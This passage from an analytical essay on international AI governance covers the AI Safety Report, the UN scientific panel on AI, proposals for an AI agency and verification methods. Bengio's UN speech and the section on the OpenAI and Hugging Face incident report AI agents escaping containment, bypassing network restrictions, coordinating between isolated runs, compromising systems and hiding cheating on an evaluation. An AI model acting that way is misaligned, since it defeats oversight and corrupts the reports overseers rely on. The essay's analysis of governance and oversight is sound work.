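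The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is even more closely connected to the Safety Report. Bengio chaired one of the four working groups that drafted the code, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first full edition, was a vice-chair of the same group. But the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, which provides for the code, before the interim report came out. The report's influence is also hard to separate from that of its authors, who would have brought their knowledge to the code without it. Haas's account of the ozone scientists has the same weakness.

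The companies' safety frameworks are even weaker evidence. Sixteen companies promised to write them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, only days after the interim report appeared, so the report had little time to influence that decision.

Governments have since discussed an agency more directly. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Canada supported the call while the United States was rejecting attempts to regulate AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

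The following day Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council and urged it to act. He began with recent events rather than the Safety Report, saying that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He called this a "moment of global awakening" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

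If he is right about the awakening, the incidents probably did more to cause it than the report did. The edition published that February had concluded that existing systems weren't capable enough for people to lose control of them altogether, so that passage can't have been what alarmed governments in September. The report may have helped them understand the incidents, and Bengio's position as its chair may have made them more willing to listen to him.

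Bengio's speech also creates a difficulty for the Safety Report, which is not allowed to recommend policies. He is free to campaign in his own name, and a well-known scientist may persuade more people than a long neutral document. But a government that dislikes his conclusions can cite the speech as a reason to distrust the report, especially as he has the final say over its wording.

### What an agency could take over

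Converting the Safety Report into a regulatory agency would be difficult because it has no assembly of member states that could vote to give it powers and no permanent institution to receive them. Governments would have to create both, and starting a new body would be simpler.

The Safety Report also gives little guidance on how to design a regulatory agency, whereas the seismologists left the CTBTO a working system. The 2026 edition reviews methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but it doesn't specify which results should stop a release, who should run the tests or how many inspectors an agency would need. Its new material includes forecasts of AI capabilities and four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030. These could help governments decide how urgently they need rules but wouldn't help inspectors check whether companies comply.

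The Safety Report has had some influence on research that a later agency might use. In May 2025, scientists who had met in Singapore published a list of priorities for AI safety research that they said built on the report. The list includes better ways to measure risk, but this is still a long way from designing and testing equipment.

The Safety Report also has no privileged data. Pouget and Dennis point out that the interim version relied on published sources and had no way to use classified or proprietary information. Bengio later invited companies to submit evidence, but they could choose what to send. UNSCEAR was in a similar position in 1955.

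The AI Security Institute, which houses the report's secretariat, has the capacity to test models. Its staff examine new models from American companies, and an international agency could learn more from their methods than from another literature review. But the institute belongs to one government and depends on the cooperation of others. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the US government had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute, and dropped the request in October 2026.

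## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Panel and could vote to change its mandate. The Safety Report has no equivalent body behind it, so the Panel is the more likely of the two to take on new functions. But the Assembly gave the Panel few functions at the start, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, voted against appointing its members.

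### What the resolution allows

In September 2024 governments promised to create the Panel in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Settling the details took almost another year, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual conference where the Panel presents its findings. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) welcomed the resolution as a substantive step towards global AI governance.

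The text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), is less than four pages long and leaves a good deal open.

| Subject | What the resolution provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two of any nationality or affiliation | Whether they can serve again |
| Publications | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary | Recommendations, and anything on military AI |
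| Evidence | Existing research | Any right to data from governments or companies |
| Contact with governments | The co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year | Government approval of the text |
| Staff and money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make public | A budget of its own |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates and members must disclose them | What happens after they do |

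The Secretary-General proposes all 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Governments may nominate candidates but have no reserved seats, whereas each member government of UNSCEAR named its own scientist.

Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI during drafting. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Compact. By the fourth revision, in July, the draft limited the Panel's own activities to that domain, and the Assembly kept that wording. A similar boundary kept fallout outside the IAEA's remit in the 1950s. The boundary is harder to draw for AI because military and civilian users can use the same model. The Panel has already concluded that it may not study the misuse of chemical and biological technology where this concerns the military. Anyone who later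 used its findings to design an inspectorate would have no assessment of military systems to work from.

The resolution does not provide for operational powers, but the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Before then, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance and pass the results to the review. Governments could use the review to expand the Panel's mandate or to close the Panel.

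The Assembly can give a UN body new tasks, but it generally cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors, which is why the IAEA needed a statute that states ratified. If the Assembly asked the Panel to collect reports of AI accidents, for example, a company could refuse to send any unless its own government required it to.

### The vote on the members

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, although at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that American diplomats did ask for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026.

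The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and objected to the UN dictating how countries govern AI. Uruguay replied on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

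Lovelace's objection is an odd description of the Panel, which can hardly dictate anything when it is not even allowed to make recommendations. It makes more sense as an objection to what might follow. American officials, like many supporters of an AI agency, seem to expect a panel to be the first step towards one, and seem to oppose the Panel for that reason.

Despite the vote, two of the panel's 40 members are American. The members come from 37 countries, and China and Germany also have two each. Members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, which requires them to promise not to take instructions from any government. The US government therefore cannot recall the two Americans, but it also has no official in the process who might come to trust the results.

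### A panel without a plenary

Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the UN Panel has no plenary of governments and no line-by-line approval. It also must report every year, whereas an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years and an IPBES cycle about three.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a modest link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, he wrote, and largely got their way.

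Both sides agreed to keep technology companies at a distance because industry pays for so much AI research. Oweke doubts they succeeded, since four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. UN bodies that work on AI compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, and Oweke describes them lobbying governments at one another's expense. He says member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office ended up coordinating it anyway, though nine officials from other parts of the UN served as rapporteurs for the first report. The editors who help draft answer to the Panel on matters of content.

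Oweke's most practical criticism is that governments could not agree on how the Panel should work, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not set out how it should make decisions, review drafts or handle conflicts of interest. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary settles such questions. Oweke also warns that policymakers may ignore the findings of a panel completely cut off from governments. He negotiated for the side that lost this argument, so he may be inclined to stress the drawbacks of the outcome.

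*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties do not show that anybody softened a finding, and the Panel had published a brief that week that was unflattering to OpenAI. But the resolution only requires members to disclose their conflicts, so the Panel had no rule from governments to cite in its defence.

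Bengio defended the Panel's separation from governments when he and his co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented their first report at the *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. He argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries and said that people who had witnessed it had advised the Panel to choose a different design.

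An AFP journalist objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue is responsible for the political work, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

One clear benefit of the strict separation is speed. The Panel's members took office in February 2026 and published in July, while the IPCC's governments have failed for two years to agree on a timetable. But, as with the Safety Report, no government has accepted any part of what the Panel published, and the 117 countries that voted for its members did so before the members had written anything.

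### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026. Ressa said the members wrote their *Preliminary Report* in about a month and a half, and they published it on 1 July. It covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
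- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mainly warns that protective measures are not keeping up with what AI systems can do. It gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be difficult for AI, on which the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. It also found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%.

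The findings on governance are the most relevant to an agency. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. Most operate within companies. The instruments do not fit together well, and few people measure whether they work. Developers decide for themselves which risks are too high for a model to be released, and no outsider checks those limits in a standard way. Government experts see mostly the test results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which are assessed independently.

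It also argues that evaluators should test the whole system people use, including its tools and users, not just the model. This would make an inspector's job harder, because a laboratory can examine a model once, but the same model may behave differently in a bank's software than in a hospital's. Many laws and codes require human oversight, but there is still no agreed way to measure it, so nobody can easily check whether a company provides it.

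The governance section opens with the "evidence dilemma", which the Panel took from Bengio and colleagues. The Panel cites their 2026 Safety Report for several other claims, so a conclusion that appears in both reports does not count as two independent assessments.

Some passages come close to prescribing policy, despite the rule against it. The Panel writes, for example, that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, a conclusion that favours its own parent organization. But when an Al Jazeera journalist asked at the launch why the Panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release, both co-chairs said that making recommendations was not their job. Bengio added that the issue had influenced what the Panel chose to investigate.

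Ressa described the findings as a floor for concern and not a ceiling, because 40 people from very different backgrounds had to accept them. That is fair for a consensus document, although no member has to endorse every point. The Panel also admits to large gaps in the evidence. It cannot yet say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it makes biological attacks easier, or how well the governance instruments work. It plans a brief on those instruments, which could help anyone designing an agency if it compares particular methods of inspection or reporting. So far the Panel has described what is missing but has not specified how to build it.

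### A dispute over the definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI in the Panel's report. The Panel writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act", and that they all learn from experience in the form of data. Salvaggio compares this with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, two phrases that the Panel's definition lacks. The OECD dropped both in 2023, and the EU's AI Act brought back only the second.

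Salvaggio argues that such language makes AI look as if nobody had made it, and that policies based on this language will overlook the people responsible. He partly blames Bengio, who warns about systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. He also thinks such warnings are free advertising for the industry because they make its products sound powerful.

Salvaggio is right about the wording, and it matters for regulation, since an agency would have to inspect and penalise companies. But the definition does not represent the rest of the report well. Salvaggio quotes a passage that traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and elsewhere the Panel complains that private firms control decisions about training data and release. Two weeks before Salvaggio's article appeared, Bengio told journalists at the launch that humans develop the technology under rules and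 incentives that societies can change. The case against Bengio is weak because the OECD had removed the reference to human-defined objectives more than two years before the Panel had any members.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Fudan University describes the two bodies as complementary, with the Panel supplying the evidence and the Dialogue discussing policy. Guterres said at the launch that the Dialogue would begin to turn the science into shared action.

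The UN offered the report as a common scientific starting point for the Dialogue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that it would present the findings to governments there and that more than 30 of its members would attend. But delegations had only five days to read the report beforehand, and the resolution did not ask them to endorse it or to negotiate rules. The resolution provides for a session of senior government representatives, thematic discussions, and a summary that the two co-chairs write themselves.

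This limits how much the Geneva meeting could have increased the Panel's influence. Two days of presentations are a weak substitute for the way the IPCC involved officials in its work.

Many governments also seem to want something other than regulation from the process. Bengio recalled that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked a lot about the AI divide, the concentration of power, and their dependence on foreign technology. The *Preliminary Report* cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It suggests that groups of countries might pool data, money and computing power, and mentions Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI.

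These demands could still help an agency. An AI body that offered access to computing power or skilled evaluators might be able to attach conditions, as the IAEA did with nuclear assistance. It would have less to offer the United States and China, which already have both.

### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published a brief on an incident that took place between May and July. OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have been separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. They also cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. According to Global Issues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages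 and files in the period examined.

This is the closest the Panel has come to investigating an event, but it had to rely on what others had found. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR had made clear it would answer a specific set of questions and would not conduct a full inquiry into the causes.

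The Panel had no right of access to OpenAI's records or staff, so it could only read what the companies and their reviewers were willing to publish. Official investigators of an aircraft crash, by contrast, can examine the wreckage without the airline's consent. American authorities were better placed than the Panel to get information from OpenAI. A group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records, and a congressional subcommittee asked it for a briefing.

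Its account of what the agents did can therefore be no more complete than those sources. The Panel's more general conclusion, which depends less on the details, is that stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), used more dramatic language, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", where "safeguarding" refers to protective measures in AI.

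In the brief, the Panel also raises the possibility that the safety of AI no longer depends only on how companies run themselves and now involves collective security too. At the UN, collective security usually means states acting together against threats to peace, mainly through the Security Council. The Council can make decisions that bind every member, which the General Assembly generally cannot. The Panel did not ask the Council to do anything, and the suggestion fits awkwardly with a mandate that excludes military matters. The wording is still significant for a body of this kind, because it treats an accident at a private company as a legitimate concern of other countries.

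The Panel argues that a failure in one place can spread across companies and borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. If so, somebody should collect reports from all of them. That would be a job for an agency with the right to receive data, but the Panel did not propose one. It reviewed how aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with accidents, for instance through compulsory reporting and independent scrutiny, and left the choice to governments.

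The brief came out about two months after the incident ended, which is very fast for an international assessment. UNSCEAR took more than two years to produce its first report. Publishing this quickly means less checking. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released this one as an advance unedited version. The companies had already disclosed the incident, so the brief probably did more to help governments interpret it than to alert them to it.

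### One chair for two bodies

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Neither body may recommend policies or demand data, but they differ considerably in other respects.

| | UN Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A General Assembly resolution of 2025 | The Bletchley summit of 2023 |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
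| Who settles the wording | 40 members, by broad consensus | Bengio, as chair |
| Secretariat | UN officials | Mostly staff of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts |
| Position of the United States | Voted against the members in February 2026 | Did not back the 2026 edition |

Sharing a chair makes it easier to divide subjects between the two panels. It also gives governments that distrust Bengio because of his campaigning a reason to distrust both.

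The UN Panel offers some protection against that problem. Bengio cannot settle its wording alone, and its members include experts from China, Russia, India and Iran. An official in Beijing who suspects the Safety Report is a British project can see that two Chinese scientists accepted the UN Panel's main findings. Their acceptance makes the findings harder to dismiss as a Western view, though it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. The Safety Report still covers technical questions in more depth, and the UN Panel relies on it.

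The UN Panel will also lose its most prominent supporter when Guterres, who proposed its members and presented its first report to the press, leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will inherit the one-year deadline he set in Barbados for a framework on AI risks, and will be in office when the Assembly decides whether the Panel should continue. Before that decision, the Panel has to deliver its first full annual report to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page. That will probably be the last full report governments have before they begin the review.

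## Proposals for an AI agency and the part they give to scientific panels

A government that wants the 2027 review to do more than renew the UN Panel can choose among several existing plans for an AI agency. The plans differ on whether the agency should develop from a scientific panel, work alongside one or do without one.

### Four bodies, or one that grows

Ho and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed four bodies in 2023. A Commission on Frontier AI would seek agreement among experts about what advanced AI could do and what could go wrong. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly check compliance. Of the other two, one would share AI with countries that cannot build it and the other would carry out safety research.

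They expected that agreement about the risks would make states more willing to join the governance organization, but they doubted that the commission would produce much agreement. It would have little research on the risks of advanced AI to review, and choosing members for political balance could make consensus harder to reach. To give states another reason to join, they suggested that countries could refuse AI products from places the organization had not certified, much as they refuse flights from places without certified safety oversight.

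Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives scientific panels a much smaller part. His agency would develop in five phases:

1. National AI institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes build up their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to develop safeguards, a word Belfield uses roughly as the IAEA does.
4. The network starts to monitor whether countries comply.
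5. Inspectors try out audits of data centres.

The Safety Report informs this process but is not one of the phases.

Under a second agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would give countries that need foreign chips a strong reason to accept inspection, but it would give the United States hardly any, because American companies design most of the chips.

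Belfield finished the paper in September 2024, when an American executive order still required developers to report their largest training runs. The agency was meant to connect national systems like this one, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the paper appeared online that July.

### The UN advisory body's verdict

In June 2023 Guterres said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, and that October he appointed an advisory body on AI. Its terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new agency. When the body's interim report came out in December, the UN (2023) announced that the report suggested tasks for "a potential institution on AI governance".

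The UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* arranged the functions of such an institution by "hardness", or roughly how much authority each would need. It also estimated how long governments would take to set up each of fifteen tasks, including these:

| Task | What it involves | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Reviewing AI policies at least every six months | 6 to 12 months |
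| Risk classification | Rating existing and upcoming models on a scale from no risk to "untenable" | 6 to 12 months |
| Standard setting | Seeking agreement with national standards bodies | 12 to 24 months |
| Norm elaboration | Negotiating rules, binding or not | 24 to 36 months |
| Enforcement | Settling disputes and assigning liability | 36 months |
| Emergency response | Maintaining off-switches and similar measures | 36 months |
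| Monitoring and verification | Checking that AI systems comply with international law | 36 months |

These estimates now look optimistic. Governments received the scientific panel's first report more than 21 months after promising to create the panel, though assessment was supposed to be among the quickest tasks. If verification overran by as much, it would take five years or more.

Governments also left two ideas from the Advisory Body's interim report out of the Panel's mandate: arrangements with companies on access to information, and the rating of individual models. A panel that rated models before their release would have been doing part of a regulator's job.

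*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, advised against creating an agency yet. It said that nobody had so far made the case for a body with monitoring and enforcement powers, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organization. Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisory body's members included senior people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which an agency would have to inspect. However, they served in a personal capacity, and the report was probably right about governments' appetite.

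The members listed developments that could justify an agency later: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain; the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state; and signs of "superintelligence". After the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, the condition about control may already be met.

The UN AI Advisory Body suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on when an agency would become necessary. The General Assembly did not give the Panel this task, but the Panel could still choose it as the subject of a thematic brief. In its final report, the Advisory Body also hinted at converting the panel, which "could be evolved to match emerging needs" if the risks outgrew the known ways of reducing them, but it did not specify what the panel might become.

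The members' main lesson from history was that a shared scientific understanding is "necessary to trigger a commonly accepted policy response". The IAEA is a counterexample, because governments approved its powers without a shared assessment. The members nevertheless used it as one of their models for monitoring severe risks.

### Two tracks, an observatory and a draft treaty

Shortly before the final report appeared, Pouget and Dennis proposed two separate scientific assessments. The UN would produce a broad one every few years to win over officials, and governments would help write it, as they do at the IPCC. A group of independent scientists would report on the risks of the most advanced AI every year, to keep up with the technology.

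The Safety Report is the independent track, but governments did not build the UN track as Pouget and Dennis had described it. Pouget and Dennis thought the UN's main advantage was that it could involve officials in the drafting, but scientists control the text of both assessments. They also warned against linking the two tracks so closely that trouble with one could spread to the other, and Bengio now leads both.

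Their plan does not lead to an agency, and they acknowledged that a shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation.

*Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which a group including Bengio wrote for a council of former General Assembly presidents, comes closer to proposing a panel first and an agency later. The group proposed an observatory to track progress towards AI with general human-level abilities and warn governments of danger. They also proposed a certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create an agency. The observatory's work would overlap with the UN Panel's, so governments could argue that they have already taken this step.

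*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, instead combines technical judgement with regulation. A technical body under a director-general would maintain limits on AI research, development and deployment. It could act quickly, but any member of an executive council could veto its decisions. According to the commentary, Taiwan's disputed status would complicate the arrangement, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

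Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) puts more weight on events, arguing that an AI crisis could lead to lasting international rules if governments are well prepared. It recommends that they draft treaty texts and agree on red lines beforehand. The test ban supports this advice, since the seismologists had a design ready when the end of the Cold War made a treaty possible. A scientific panel could help governments prepare, but only if they let it work on designs as well as evidence.

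### Should the same body assess and regulate?

Velasco and colleagues claim that separating assessment from regulation "consistently enhances credibility". When they published this, Velasco was head of AI policy at the UN office that now coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so she had some interest in defending the Panel's design.

Speed is a fairly good argument for keeping scientific assessment separate from regulation. The UN Panel could publish its brief on the OpenAI incident quickly partly because no restriction on any company depended on it. If its findings automatically triggered rules, companies and governments would have reason to fight over every draft. A combined body might publish more slowly but act sooner, because it would not have to wait for another institution to take up its findings. The time taken to act matters because, as Hatz reports, some critics of the nuclear analogy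 object that AI develops faster than institutions can respond.

A combined body would have much better access to evidence. The IAEA bases its conclusions on measurements its own inspectors take, whereas the UN Panel has to rely on what others publish.

The evidence on trust is weaker than Velasco and colleagues suggest. The UN Panel has no powers, and the United States voted against its members anyway. The IAEA has powers, and using them has sometimes made its findings more credible. In March 2003 its director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded later that month, partly on the claim that such a programme existed, and its own investigators later found that it did not. The inspectors were right because they could visit the sites, and their powers did not make them defer to the agency's most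 influential member.

The European Union's AI Act gives a scientific panel a way to get information from AI developers without making it a regulator. The panel's independent experts can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model. They do not have to depend on published evidence, because they can ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission can also test the model and, unlike the panel, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

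A similar arrangement would probably suit the UN Panel better than complete separation or a merger. But it would require an authority with legal power over companies, and the UN has no such authority for AI.

### What an agency would need

The two existing panels lack nearly everything that an inspectorate requires. The General Assembly could supply some of it by resolution.

| Requirement | What the panels have now | What the Assembly could add | What needs a treaty or other binding law |
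|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A resolution for the UN Panel, none for the Safety Report | A new UN body with a governing board | Duties that bind states and companies |
| Access | Published evidence and whatever companies send | A request to share models and data | A right to test models and enter data centres |
| Technical staff | Experts with other jobs, and small secretariats | Posts for engineers and testers | Legal protection for inspectors at work in a country |
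| Money | UN resources and donations, or British funding | A share of the UN's regular budget | Compulsory contributions to a separate agency |
| Procedure for violations | None | Public reports and appeals to comply | Binding orders and penalties |

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary bodies and, by a two-thirds majority, to fund them, so the Assembly could give the Panel permanent engineers. The United States could not veto this, but it could withhold its 22% share of the UN's regular budget. Money would be a serious constraint in any case, since the IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year.

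The Assembly can also arrange investigations. In 1987 it asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of the use of chemical or biological weapons. UN experts followed this procedure in Syria in 2013 and confirmed a sarin attack near Damascus, but they needed the Syrian government's permission to enter the country. Governments could set up a similar procedure for AI accidents without a treaty, but investigators would still need permission to enter the country where the accident happened.

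A general duty to admit inspectors or stop a dangerous training run would need a treaty. The Security Council can impose inspections on a single country, as it did on Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

Inspectors would also need something to measure. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a training run that the company has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing. If a company secretly uses 1% of its chips for such a run, and every one of those chips would fail the test, the chance of catching at least one is:

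chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of chips the auditor challenges. It reaches 95% at about 300 chips, even in a very large data centre. But an auditor cannot challenge a chip that nobody has declared, which is why Belfield also wants a registry of chips.

Verification is harder than this arithmetic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main international proposals, including Belfield's, depend on technical mechanisms "that do not yet exist at governance grade". These include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a company trained a model within the rules. Negotiators who agreed on a treaty today would therefore be in a worse position than the test ban's negotiators, who already had a working seismic network.

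### Who is doing the design work

The closest equivalent to the seismologists' group is the network of national AI institutes. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, launched it in November 2024. It has since run several joint tests.

For the launch, the institutes tested a Meta model's general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how they ran the test could change the results. In a second exercise, in 2025, they tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' protections were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people had to check the automatic grading. In a third exercise that year, the institutes tested AI agents, looking at data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity.

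Like the early seismic trials, these exercises exposed practical problems that an agency would otherwise discover too late, but they were much less demanding. The first two used models that anyone can download, and none of the three involved inspecting a data centre or dealing with a company that was hiding something. China was not a founding member of the network, whereas both superpowers took part in the seismologists' group. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

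Private evaluators have recently gained closer access to AI companies than either panel has. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, which had investigated the OpenAI incident, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

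OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's first assessment under closer access shows how valuable such access can be. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report could have worked this out from published papers. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

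The comparison with bank examiners therefore overstates METR's independence. A bank cannot choose its examiners, limit what they look at or end the arrangement, because their powers come from the law, whereas METR gets its access from Anthropic. A future agency could copy METR's methods, such as how it decides which records to request and how it protects trade secrets, but the agency would need its own legal right to use them.

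The institutes and evaluators are doing some of the work needed to plan an agency, but piecemeal. Governments gave the seismologists a single mandate to design a whole system, including its costs. The joint tests and the evaluators' agreements cover particular models and companies, so somebody would still have to turn the results into a plan for an agency.

### What governments want

Britain has the most active plan. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027.

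The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

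The announcement does not propose an agency, but an agency could organise independent checks and incident reports. Burnham also promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. If governments adopt those standards, the institute will have supplied part of a blueprint.

Burnham based his warning on conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. His announcement mentions neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel. The institute's staff help to run the Safety Report, so the report may have influenced him indirectly. Even so, the announcement is some evidence that governments now listen more to people who test models than to people who review the literature.

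Britain is also asking other countries for more than it has required at home. It will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, the prime minister is asking companies to cooperate with the institute.

Krasodomski (2026) points out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies are obstacles, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting.

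American opposition to a UN agency began before Trump's second term. In 2024 the Biden administration told the UN AI Advisory Body that it would be "premature to call for establishing new UN governance mechanisms", and wanted existing agencies to continue their own work on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The United States may object less to testing than to the UN, since in October 2026 it dropped its request that American companies withhold new models from the British institute.

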